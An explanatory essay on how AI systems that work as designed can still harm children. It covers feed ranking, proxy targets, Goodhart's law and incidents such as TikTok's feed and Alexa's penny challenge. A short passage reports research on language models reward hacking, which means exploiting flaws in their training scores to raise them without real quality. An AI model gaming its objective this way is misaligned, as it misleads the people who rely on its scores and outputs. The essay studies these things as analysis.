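# How AI systems that work as designed can harm children

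## What it means for a system to harm a child without failing

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which TikTok's recommendation feed, the software that picks and orders videos for each user, showed vulnerable teenagers in France more and more material about suicide. The feed could do this without malfunctioning, because it is designed to find whatever a user will probably keep watching.

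An AI system can harm a child while meeting every requirement its makers wrote, as well as when it breaks or somebody uses it against the child. *Informing Age-Appropriate AI* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) mentions children encountering AI in connected toys, tutoring software, content filters, social robots and game recommendations. It uses UNICEF's division of AI systems into those made for children, those not made for children but used by them, and those that affect children whether or not they use them. A general-purpose chatbot usually belongs to the second group. Software that scores pupils for a school may affect a child who never sees it.

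### Working as designed, malfunction and misuse

A system works as designed when it does what its makers specified, for a user and a use they expected or could have expected. A malfunction is a departure from the specification, such as a crash or a wrong detection. Misuse means using a system to do harm that its makers did not intend. A child is anyone under 18, as in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

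A twelve-year-old who types a false birth date into an app with a minimum age of 13 is a user the makers could have expected because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, age declarations are unverified and trivial to get round. Harm to her still counts, even if the terms of service prohibit her from using the app.

The definitions do not settle who decides what the specification was. Companies seldom publish their specifications, and a company that describes its specification after an accident has a stake in what that description says.

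### Accidents without faults

Engineers encountered this problem long before children used chatbots. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT, starts by disputing the belief that accidents cannot happen if no part fails. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and which engineers expected. The programmers had learned that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

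Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component or a whole system to perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. Reliability is the probability that it meets those requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

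The chemical plant is a better model for a recommendation feed than the lander is. Leveson separates a system's mission (make chemicals) from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission (do not poison the neighbours). A plant without that constraint will pollute even when nothing inside it malfunctions. Likewise, a feed whose specification covers viewing time but not the viewer's sleep can keep a child awake while working as designed.

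In a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Leveson writes that she has looked at hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. The flaws were in the requirements. Testing cannot find such flaws, because it only checks whether software meets its requirements. Her count comes from one expert's career, spent on systems such as rockets and aircraft, and is not a representative sample. She also holds that software by itself cannot be unsafe, since physical harm usually takes physical energy. Damage to a child's mood or schooling releases no energy, so applying her account to such harm means extending it. The definition of "accident" she wants in her book is broad enough to allow this, as it covers every kind of major loss, including lost money and lost information.

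The car industry has a standard based on a similar idea. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a series, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. (A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some foreseeable conditions.) That series is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe. This is a poor assumption for vehicles that use cameras and sensors to interpret the road, so ISO (2022) published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazardous behaviour in systems without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses.

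ISO traces such behaviour to two kinds of shortfall. The first is an insufficiency of specification, where the makers asked for the wrong thing or for too little. For example, an adaptive cruise control with an incomplete rule about following distance works as designed but drives dangerously close to the car in front. The second is a performance insufficiency, where the technology reaches its limits, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. This wrong detection is a malfunction, although ISO distinguishes it from a fault.

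ISO uses "misuse" to mean use that the manufacturer did not intend, such as falling asleep while using a driving assistant that needs supervision. The term excludes deliberate harm. ISO expects manufacturers to plan for misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. The twelve-year-old with the false birth date is much more like the sleeping driver than a criminal. The standard doesn't bind app makers, because it covers only road vehicles in series production. ISO already lists it for revision.

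### The argument in four premises

The case that harm without failure is a problem of its own rests on four premises.

1. The system pursues a specified target.
2. The target is not the child's interest.
3. Pursuing the target can lower that interest.
4. The makers could have foreseen this.

If all these conditions hold, making the system more reliable will not protect the child. It could make things worse, because a more reliable system is better at meeting its target. Protecting the child requires changing the target or adding constraints to it.

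The optimisation target is the quantity that makers build or train a system to increase. The surest way to identify it is to look inside the company. 5Rights Foundation's *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* (2021), a position paper from a charity for children's rights online, describes how a regulator might do this by interviewing the people involved, reading product documents, emails and meeting notes, and asking what the model optimises for and how it weighs its inputs. Outsiders can also infer a target from a system's behaviour, but less reliably. A feed that shows a girl upsetting videos may be maximising her viewing time, or it may be bad at predicting what she likes.

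A system's target nearly always differs from the child's interest, so the difference alone is little evidence of harm. Nobody can measure a child's interest directly, so makers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and many proxies do no damage.

The main dispute is whether pursuing the system's target harms the child's interests. Showing that it does requires causal evidence, because a correlation between heavy use and unhappiness may only mean that unhappy children use an app more. The best evidence would come from comparing similar children, some using the usual system and the rest using a version with a different target. 5Rights Foundation distinguishes a system's outputs, which show whether the model performs as intended, from its outcomes, which are its effects in the world. A company can monitor outputs constantly without learning anything about outcomes. One well-documented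 case is enough to show that such a system can harm children, but a parent or regulator also needs to know how many children are harmed and how badly.

Foresight depends on what the makers' own research, users' complaints or published studies had shown before release. Documents from the time are better evidence than later expert opinion, because harm tends to look predictable after it has happened. Foreseeing harm also requires more than knowing who the users are. A company might know that twelve-year-olds use its service and have no reason yet to think that it hurts them. In that case the first three premises could still be true, and there would be good reason to change the system but not much reason to blame the people who built it.

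### Why children differ

Much of this argument would also apply to adults who use feeds and chatbots. But the gap between what a system is designed to optimize and what is good for its user is probably wider for children, and fewer people are in a position to notice it.

Self-control develops through childhood and adolescence, so what a fourteen-year-old taps at midnight is weak evidence of what is good for her, or even of what she would choose the next morning. Adults' taps are imperfect evidence too, but a system that learns from taps treats them all as reliable. Children also defer to authority. Jiao and colleagues argue that a child is more likely than an adult to follow unsafe advice from a system that poses as a tutor or an expert.

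Children often don't choose the AI systems that harm them. A school buys the learning software, and a parent sets up the speaker in the kitchen. Jiao and colleagues observe that the harmed child is frequently somebody who never accepted the terms, never configured the system and has no way to seek redress. A pupil also cannot stop using her school's software, so the familiar defence of consumer products, that dissatisfied customers leave, does not apply to her.

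Some harm will show only years later. Wang and colleagues give the example of data about children, which may affect them for the rest of their lives, and suggest that unequal treatment by a system could have a greater effect in the formative years. A developer who tests a change for two weeks cannot see an effect that takes five years to appear. The delay also makes causal evidence harder to gather, because the product will have changed many times before the results come in.

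These claims are general, and "under 18" covers both a toddler with a talking toy and a seventeen-year-old with a part-time job. Judging how much they matter for a particular product requires evidence about that product and that age. Rule-makers had made little use of these claims by 2022. Wang and colleagues compared three general frameworks for AI with three frameworks for children in the digital world, and found only limited attention to children's particular needs in the general ones.

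### The record of reported incidents

Nobody has counted the children harmed by AI systems that were working as designed. The closest thing to a count is an October 2026 study by Jiao and colleagues, which covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and be reported in enough detail to categorize. Incidents that posed only a credible risk of harm also counted.

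The team gave each incident one code for harm to the individual, one for harm to the wider population, and one for its primary "failure mode", the mechanism closest to the harm. The failure modes fall into four families.

| Family | Incidents | Share | Largest codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398); breach of governance or regulation (227); over-reliance or misleading human-like design (146) |
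| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model or technical | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128); fabrication (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Roughly, a system violates contextual norms when it is used in the wrong place. For example, My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, discussed age-inappropriate subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Model errors account for only about one in seven incidents, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model could pass every benchmark and still do severe harm.

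The study does not count the incidents in which a system worked as designed, and 779 should not be read as that number. The study takes "failure mode" from safety engineering, where it means the particular way in which a system departs from its intended function, so it has no code for a system that worked as intended. In practice it applies a looser test, the nearest mechanism that implicates the system in the harm, and so includes such cases under other codes, alongside plain breaches of the rules such as Amazon's retention of children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked for their deletion. The code for over-reliance or misleading human-like design probably comes closest to harm by design. Its 146 incidents include the suicide of a fourteen-year-old after months of conversation with a companion chatbot.

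The misuse family can include harms from systems that worked as designed. Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The study correctly classifies this as malicious use, but the app also did exactly what its makers built it to do.

Two members of the team independently coded a random 150 incidents, and on failure modes they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the coders disagreed about a third as much as they would have by coding at random. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and 0.67 is the bottom of the range for tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call everything that depends on these codes provisional. The coders had the most trouble telling contextual norms from governance, and improper use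 from malicious use. Each of these pairs appears to fall within a single family, so the four family totals may be more reliable than the figures for individual failure modes. This is a guess, because the paper reports no agreement figure for the families.

A bigger difficulty is that an incident report needs a specific event, and there may never be one when a child grows dependent on an app over two years. Sexualised imagery does produce such events, and sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up 447 incidents, a third of the total, against 79 for addiction or compulsive use. At least 216 of the 779 deployment cases concern sexual material, so even that family is less about feeds and chatbots than its name suggests. The sources are mainly in English, and one product can generate many entries. The counts cover only what reached journalists, courts and regulators, and they provide very little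 information about how often each harm occurs.

### Whether the systems work at all

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) challenge the premise that AI systems work as designed. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, they argue that deployed systems often do not work, and that critics who debate the systems' intended effects credit them with abilities they lack. They borrow the term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. One relevant example is researchers who accept companies' claims that recommendation models can steer what people buy or how they vote, when the models have little power to do either. They also argue that the fear of misspecified objectives presumes the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the only hard part left is choosing the objective.

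They back this with 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which, on their reading, the technology failed. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy. What went wrong there is clear without a theory of targets and interests. A product that does not work also has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it is much easier to decide what to do about it.

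The objection is strong against tools that claim to detect or predict something about a child, such as emotion or future failure, because the first question about them is whether their predictions are accurate. It is weaker against systems whose makers can check every hour whether they are meeting their target. The makers of a feed can measure whether viewing time is rising, and the feed can raise it without any deep power over anyone's mind. The objection has also weakened for chatbots. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could point to language models that mishandled misspellings and the word "not", but the models have become much more capable since.

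Some of the disagreement is about words. Raji and colleagues admit that functionality is hard to define, and they find fault with each definition they try. One definition is fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. Another is meeting the vendor's claims, but the vendor may have picked a specification that does not solve the problem. Their list of ways a system can fail to work includes bad design specifications and missing safety features, such as the lack of any working appeal. They would therefore say that much of what Leveson would call reliable but unsafe is broken. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints their list under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", where a reader could easily mistake a bad specification for a bug.

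It seems right that anyone who claims a system harms children by succeeding should first show that it succeeds.

### Two cases on the boundary

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, ate a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag. A gun-detection system from the company Omnilert, which scans images from about 7,000 school cameras, had raised an alert. School officials and the company later said the technology had worked as intended, the Banner reported.

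A detector that reports a gun where there is none has malfunctioned, even if the company expected some false alarms, so this is not a case of harm without failure. They do have some grounds for saying that the system worked as designed. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software rates possible weapons, Omnilert's staff review the alerts that pass a threshold, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. Such a system is designed on the assumption that false alarms will occur and that people will catch them. But if expecting errors were enough to make them part of the design, a maker could excuse any error by announcing an error rate in advance. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the movement of the student's hand, not the bag, had looked like a threat. That changes the explanation of the error,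 but the detection was still wrong.

The wrong detection alone did not put anyone in handcuffs. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and told the school's resource officer, who called the police, according to The Hub News, in *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*. Jiao and colleagues code the case as a reliability failure and name the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing factor. That does not fit this account, in which staff checked the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal acted without knowing they had. This part of the case resembles Leveson's lander, because a more accurate detector would have spared Allen that evening but left the procedure in place for the next false alarm. When four students sued in November 2026, their complaint also criticised the procedure,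 accusing school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*.

The other case is the "penny challenge" of 2021, in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Jiao and colleagues list it under psychological harm, even though the danger was electrocution. Whether Alexa malfunctioned depends on what it was supposed to do. If the specification was to find a popular challenge and read it out, Alexa met it, and the fault lay in the specification, which ignored what the challenge could do to the person who tried it. ISO would call that specification insufficient. But Leveson counts assumed requirements along with written ones, and Amazon's engineers would almost certainly have accepted that Alexa's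 answers should not electrocute customers. On that view, Alexa malfunctioned. Raji and colleagues would agree, judging by a similar case they describe, in which Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.

Alexa's dangerous answer is better classed as a malfunction, and that judgment does not depend on Amazon's account of its own specification. The answer served none of Amazon's goals for Alexa, so Amazon could block it without losing anything it wanted from the product. But when a feed is built to increase viewing time, a video that keeps a distressed teenager watching at two in the morning serves that goal, and the company loses some viewing time if it removes the video.

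## How a measured target can part from a child's interest

A company may have a decent reason for designing a feed to increase viewing time. Children who watch a programme to the end usually like it more than children who switch it off, so minutes watched are some evidence of enjoyment. Problems can arise once software optimises for viewing time.

Makers rely on proxies like this because they cannot measure a child's interest directly. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education and step counts for health.

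Developers usually rely on past data to choose a target. Suppose the maker of a maths game finds that children who play longer learn more. That finding comes from children who chose how long to play the game as it was then. The maker now sets software to increase playing time. The software repeatedly tries changes, such as an extra reward, a later reminder or a level that is hard to leave, and keeps whatever adds minutes. After enough rounds, children are playing for longer than any child in the original data, and some play mainly to avoid losing a streak. The original correlation is not evidence of how playing this way affects them.

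*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models exploit flaws in the scores used to train them, describes the same sequence in language models. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, the model produces kinds of output that the scoring data did not cover, and the score depends mostly on superficial features. A system that is better at raising its score reaches this point sooner and goes further past it, so it can do more harm than a weaker system, which may never reach it.

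*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, states formally that the policy that scores highest on a proxy may not do best on the goal, even when the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. The correlation describes outcomes people have already observed, while the choice of policy depends on the outcomes each policy would cause.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

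Economists ran into this problem in the early 1970s, when central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had targeted were the worst affected. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his account, reposted by a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

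Neither wording mentions harm. A measure can become useless without anybody being worse off.

Campbell's law goes further. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the 1970s about how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching, but that they lost their value and distorted the teaching once scores became its goal. He admitted that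 his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

The second half of Campbell's law, that a measure used for decisions tends to distort the process it monitors, matters more for a child. A misleading score misleads whoever reads it, but the pupils in Texarkana also spent lessons on answers they could use only once. Campbell was describing people with money or a career at stake. Software has no such stake, but an optimiser can still find a shortcut by trial and error if it raises the score.

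### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between proxy and goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant's "regressional" variant comes from noise in the measure. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so a school that fills an advanced class from one test will admit some children who merely had a good day. They say no inexact measure can avoid this.

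In the "extremal" variant, pushing the proxy to unusual values creates conditions in which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Twenty minutes of bedtime stories may help a child to settle, but three hours will keep her up. This can happen because the maker fitted too simple a model to the data, or because the world behaves differently past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change comes abruptly as a system scales up.

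The "causal" variant arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, pupils who log in to a homework site every day may do well because their parents take an interest. If so, a prize for logging in will produce more logins but no more learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

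The "adversarial" variant requires a second party with different aims. If a video service promotes children's clips labeled "educational", producers will put that label on ordinary cartoons.

The four often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right. Regressional failure behaves so differently from the other three that it deserves a separate explanation.

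### An invented example with noise alone

A team has many candidate designs for a reading app. Each has a true value to the child relative to the current design, so a negative value means children would be worse off. The team cannot see this value, only a proxy score equal to the value plus noise. Value and noise are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. Variance, a measure of spread, is 1 for the value and 3 for the noise.

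The score therefore has a variance of 4, of which the value contributes a quarter, so the expected value of a design is a quarter of its score. A design that scores 4 has an expected value of 1, and one that scores 8 has an expected value of 2. On average, noise alone shrinks a gain without turning it into a loss, though a design that scores 4 still has about a 12% chance of being worse than the current one. A team that knows the two variances can correct for the noise by dividing every score by 4.

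Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give a more general formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the value has variance a, the noise has variance b and their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) is c, then the expected value among designs that score above a high threshold is roughly the threshold times (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, the expected value is again a quarter of the threshold. Their proof assumes that the value varies more than the noise, which is untrue here, but the ratio still holds when the two are independent. In this case, which they call "benign", the score gets worse at separating good designs from very good ones as the threshold rises, but the average value keeps increasing.

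Under this formula, noise does damage only if the ratio is negative, which requires c to be below −a. In that case, whatever inflates the score also tends to hurt the child, and by a lot. But a + c is also the covariance between the score and the value, so if it were negative, higher scores would have gone with worse outcomes for the child in the past data too, and a maker who checked would not have chosen that score. As long as everything is normally distributed and the team picks only among designs like those it checked, a proxy that tracked the child's interest in the past will continue to track it.

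### An invented example with a turning point

Let m be the number of minutes a child uses an app each day, and let the value to her be m − m²/120. The first term is what she gains from using the app. The second is what she loses in sleep, homework and time with friends, and it grows proportionally faster than the first.

Suppose the children in the maker's data use the app for between 0 and 30 minutes, with their times spread evenly across that range. The correlation between minutes and value is then above 0.99, and the best-fitting straight line predicts a value of 1.25 + 0.75m for m minutes of use.

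| Minutes a day (the metric) | Value predicted by the line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.75 | 22.5 |
| 60 | 46.25 | 30 |
| 90 | 68.75 | 22.5 |
| 120 | 91.25 | 0 |
| 150 | 113.75 | −37.5 |

Going from 30 to 60 minutes is good for the child, and a maker who checked on her at that point could truthfully report an improvement. The metric rises in every row, but the value to her peaks at 60 minutes. At 90 she is no better off than she was at 30, at 120 she is no better off than she would be without the app, and at 150 she has lost more than she ever gained. An optimiser that can add two hours to her day therefore harms her, although one that could add only half an hour would have helped.

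An imperfect correlation alone does not produce this result. The first proxy was much less accurate than the second, yet selecting on it remained worthwhile at every score. Optimisation does harm on average only if, at high levels, further increases in the target tend to go against the child's interest. Anyone who claims that a product causes such harm needs evidence of this reversal. The example doesn't provide that evidence, because its formula assumes the reversal.

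A proxy can also turn against its goal if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Most of the highest scores result from a huge error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a worse case, in which the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal, so the goal's expected value approaches its minimum as the score rises. With one setting of their model, doubling the threshold score cuts the expected value to a quarter. They call for research into how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications.

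### The case for using proxies anyway

A paediatrician's weight chart is a useful proxy for health. A maker who refused to use any proxy would have to guess what was good for children, and would probably do worse. The record of AI systems that exploit their targets is also fairly reassuring. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) worry about disaster from very capable AI, but they acknowledge that most examples in earlier research are benign and that designers can typically fix the target.

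In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) present a model in which a proxy can match people's true values as closely as anyone likes, short of perfectly, and still lead to the worst possible outcome when an optimiser with unlimited power pursues it. In their simplest example, the proxy agrees with people about three of the four switch settings at a railway junction but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because they prove only that such proxies exist and do not address how likely one is. They describe the proxy in their main proof as not particularly natural, and they expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

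This is a good reason to think that an imperfect target need not end badly, but it is less reassuring when the target is minutes of use. A child who spent all 24 hours of the day on an app would not sleep, so at some point extra minutes must start to do harm. It is uncertain where that point is and whether real products push children past it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this kind of turning point across a wide range of environments in which software learns by trial and error.

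### When optimising a proxy is safe

The theory is about abstract agents and language models, so it applies to a maths game only by analogy. It suggests two situations in which a maker can safely optimise a proxy.

In the first case, the child's interest keeps rising with the proxy over the whole range the system can reach. This requires several conditions to hold.

- The relationship holds at the levels the optimiser will reach and under the methods it will use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same demand, that designers validate a proxy under the pressures it will guide. Data from children who chose to play for 20 minutes cannot meet it for a system that can keep them playing for two hours.
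- Extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.
- The system can raise the proxy only by doing the child some good, and nobody else can profit by faking it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest using several measures at once to reduce the errors. But the maker then has to weigh the measures against each other. Cross and colleagues show that a target can include everything people care about and still lead to very bad results if it gets the trade-offs wrong. In their example, a restaurant is run by software whose target counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the software buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction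 altogether. A learning game that counted both enjoyment and progress could sacrifice progress in the same way.

In the second situation, the child's interest would eventually decline if the system kept optimising, but the system stops before that point. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information designers can supply about what they want, some proxy built from it will do better than acting with no information, provided the optimisation is gentle enough. In their model, catastrophe comes from competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe. They mention two ways to hold a system back, stopping its training early and penalising it for moving far from its starting behaviour. Cross and colleagues favour "quantilizers", which pick from, say, the top tenth of the options instead of always taking the best one. A system that optimises less will also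 miss some of the good it could have done.

Restraint also requires knowing when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that generate several answers and use a proxy score to choose among them. As selection gets stricter, the proxy score keeps rising, but the true quality of the chosen answer has at most one peak. The paper's method for finding the stopping point needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Similarly, the maker of the invented app couldn't work out from recorded minutes alone that it should stop at 60. Somebody would have to find out how the children were doing, individually as well as on average, because a 60-minute limit comes too late for a child who starts doing worse after 30.

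## How recommendation feeds pursue children's attention

A feed keeps a child on an app longer by choosing what she sees next. On X, formerly Twitter, people write about 400 million posts a day, and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The company's broad aim is to keep people entertained so that they see advertisements, but that aim is too vague to determine which post to show someone at a given moment, so the software has to score every post. Most large platforms do this by predicting engagement, meaning recorded activity such as time spent, clicks, likes, replies and return visits.

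### From a stock of posts to the next video

X is not a children's service, but it has published much of its code, so outsiders can describe its feed in more detail than most other feeds. The feed runs the following steps in order.

1. Software gathers candidates when the user opens the app. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at about 1,700. Some come from accounts she follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match a model of her interests.
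2. A model predicts what she would do with each candidate. Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists the actions that X's 2026 model covers, among them liking, replying, watching more than half of a video and lingering. It also predicts whether she would press "not interested", mute, block or report.
3. The software turns the predictions into one score: score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action).
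4. It puts the candidates in order of score and removes posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Some of this filtering happens before the scoring.
5. It mixes in advertisements and shows her the result.
6. It records what she does, and her response becomes data for the next round of predictions.

TikTok's feed appears to work similarly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 news report that TikTok's software predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

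*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the step 3 weights that X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5 for a reply. Li and Gao point out that the platform forecasts whether a user will reply, but makes a judgment about how much a reply is worth.

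Publishing a feed's code does not let a parent work out what her daughter will see. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

Employees also change the system. Designers usually try a new version on some users and compare their clicks, purchases or time spent with everyone else's, according to *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a company can maximise a measure: the ranking formula, the test used to decide whether to launch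 a change, a team's goals over 6 to 12 months, and the goals of the whole company. So a company could truthfully say that its formula does not maximise time spent, while launching only changes that increase it.

### Three videos for a 13-year-old

Suppose a feed has three videos left to show a 13-year-old girl and predicts only whether she will finish each one, like it or comment on it. The feed could weight these actions in three ways. All the numbers are invented. The first gives finishing the most weight (4 for finishing, 1 for a like and 2 for a comment). The second gives comments the most (1 for finishing, 1 for a like and 10 for a comment), and the third gives likes the most (1 for finishing, 5 for a like and 2 for a comment).

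| Video | Finishes | Likes | Comments | Score, watching favoured | Score, comments favoured | Score, likes favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's football clip | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.70 | **2.10** |
| Crash-diet video | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **3.34** | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| Row between two influencers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.45 | **2.55** | 1.15 |

Each set of weights puts a different video first, even though the girl and the predictions about her stay the same. Someone at the company decided, without ever choosing to show her a crash diet, that finishing a video should count four times as much as liking it, perhaps after a test in which that setting did well with millions of people.

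Cunningham and colleagues say real formulas often contain hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms tend to change their weights frequently.

### Scrolling, autoplay, notifications and like counts

Ranking settles which video comes next. Other parts of the design affect whether the girl watches a next one at all.

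Infinite scroll loads more items as a child nears the bottom of the screen, so she never reaches an end where she would have to decide whether to carry on. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and the software then records viewing time for a video she never picked. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video feeds, warns that viewing time depends partly on a video's length and does not always reflect interest.

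Notifications bring her back to the feed, and each return gives it another session in which to rank content and learn from what she does. She could turn them off, but young users rarely change their settings and find it "overwhelming" to try, according to internal Meta documents from 2022 that are quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit and cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Visible like counts give a child who has posted something a reason to come back and check, and they show everyone else what is popular. Another Meta document in the same lawsuit compares two ways of offering to hide them. When users had to turn hiding on, 0.72% did. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The default made nearly a fiftyfold difference, so the low opt-in rate is not a reliable measure of how many people want to see the counts. But hiding the counts did little for users. An internal Instagram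 study found 2% fewer reports of negative social comparison and no effect on general well-being.

### When more viewing means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formally model how people can spend longer on something and get less out of it. They compare a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

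Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side, "system 1", and a considered side, "system 2", whose preferences they take to be what she really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next item without asking herself whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
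- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. They call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. They call this its moreishness.

A session has two phases. During the first she is getting something from the feed, and it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as system 1 keeps responding. That takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives:

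- expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 never opens the app. In an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
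| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

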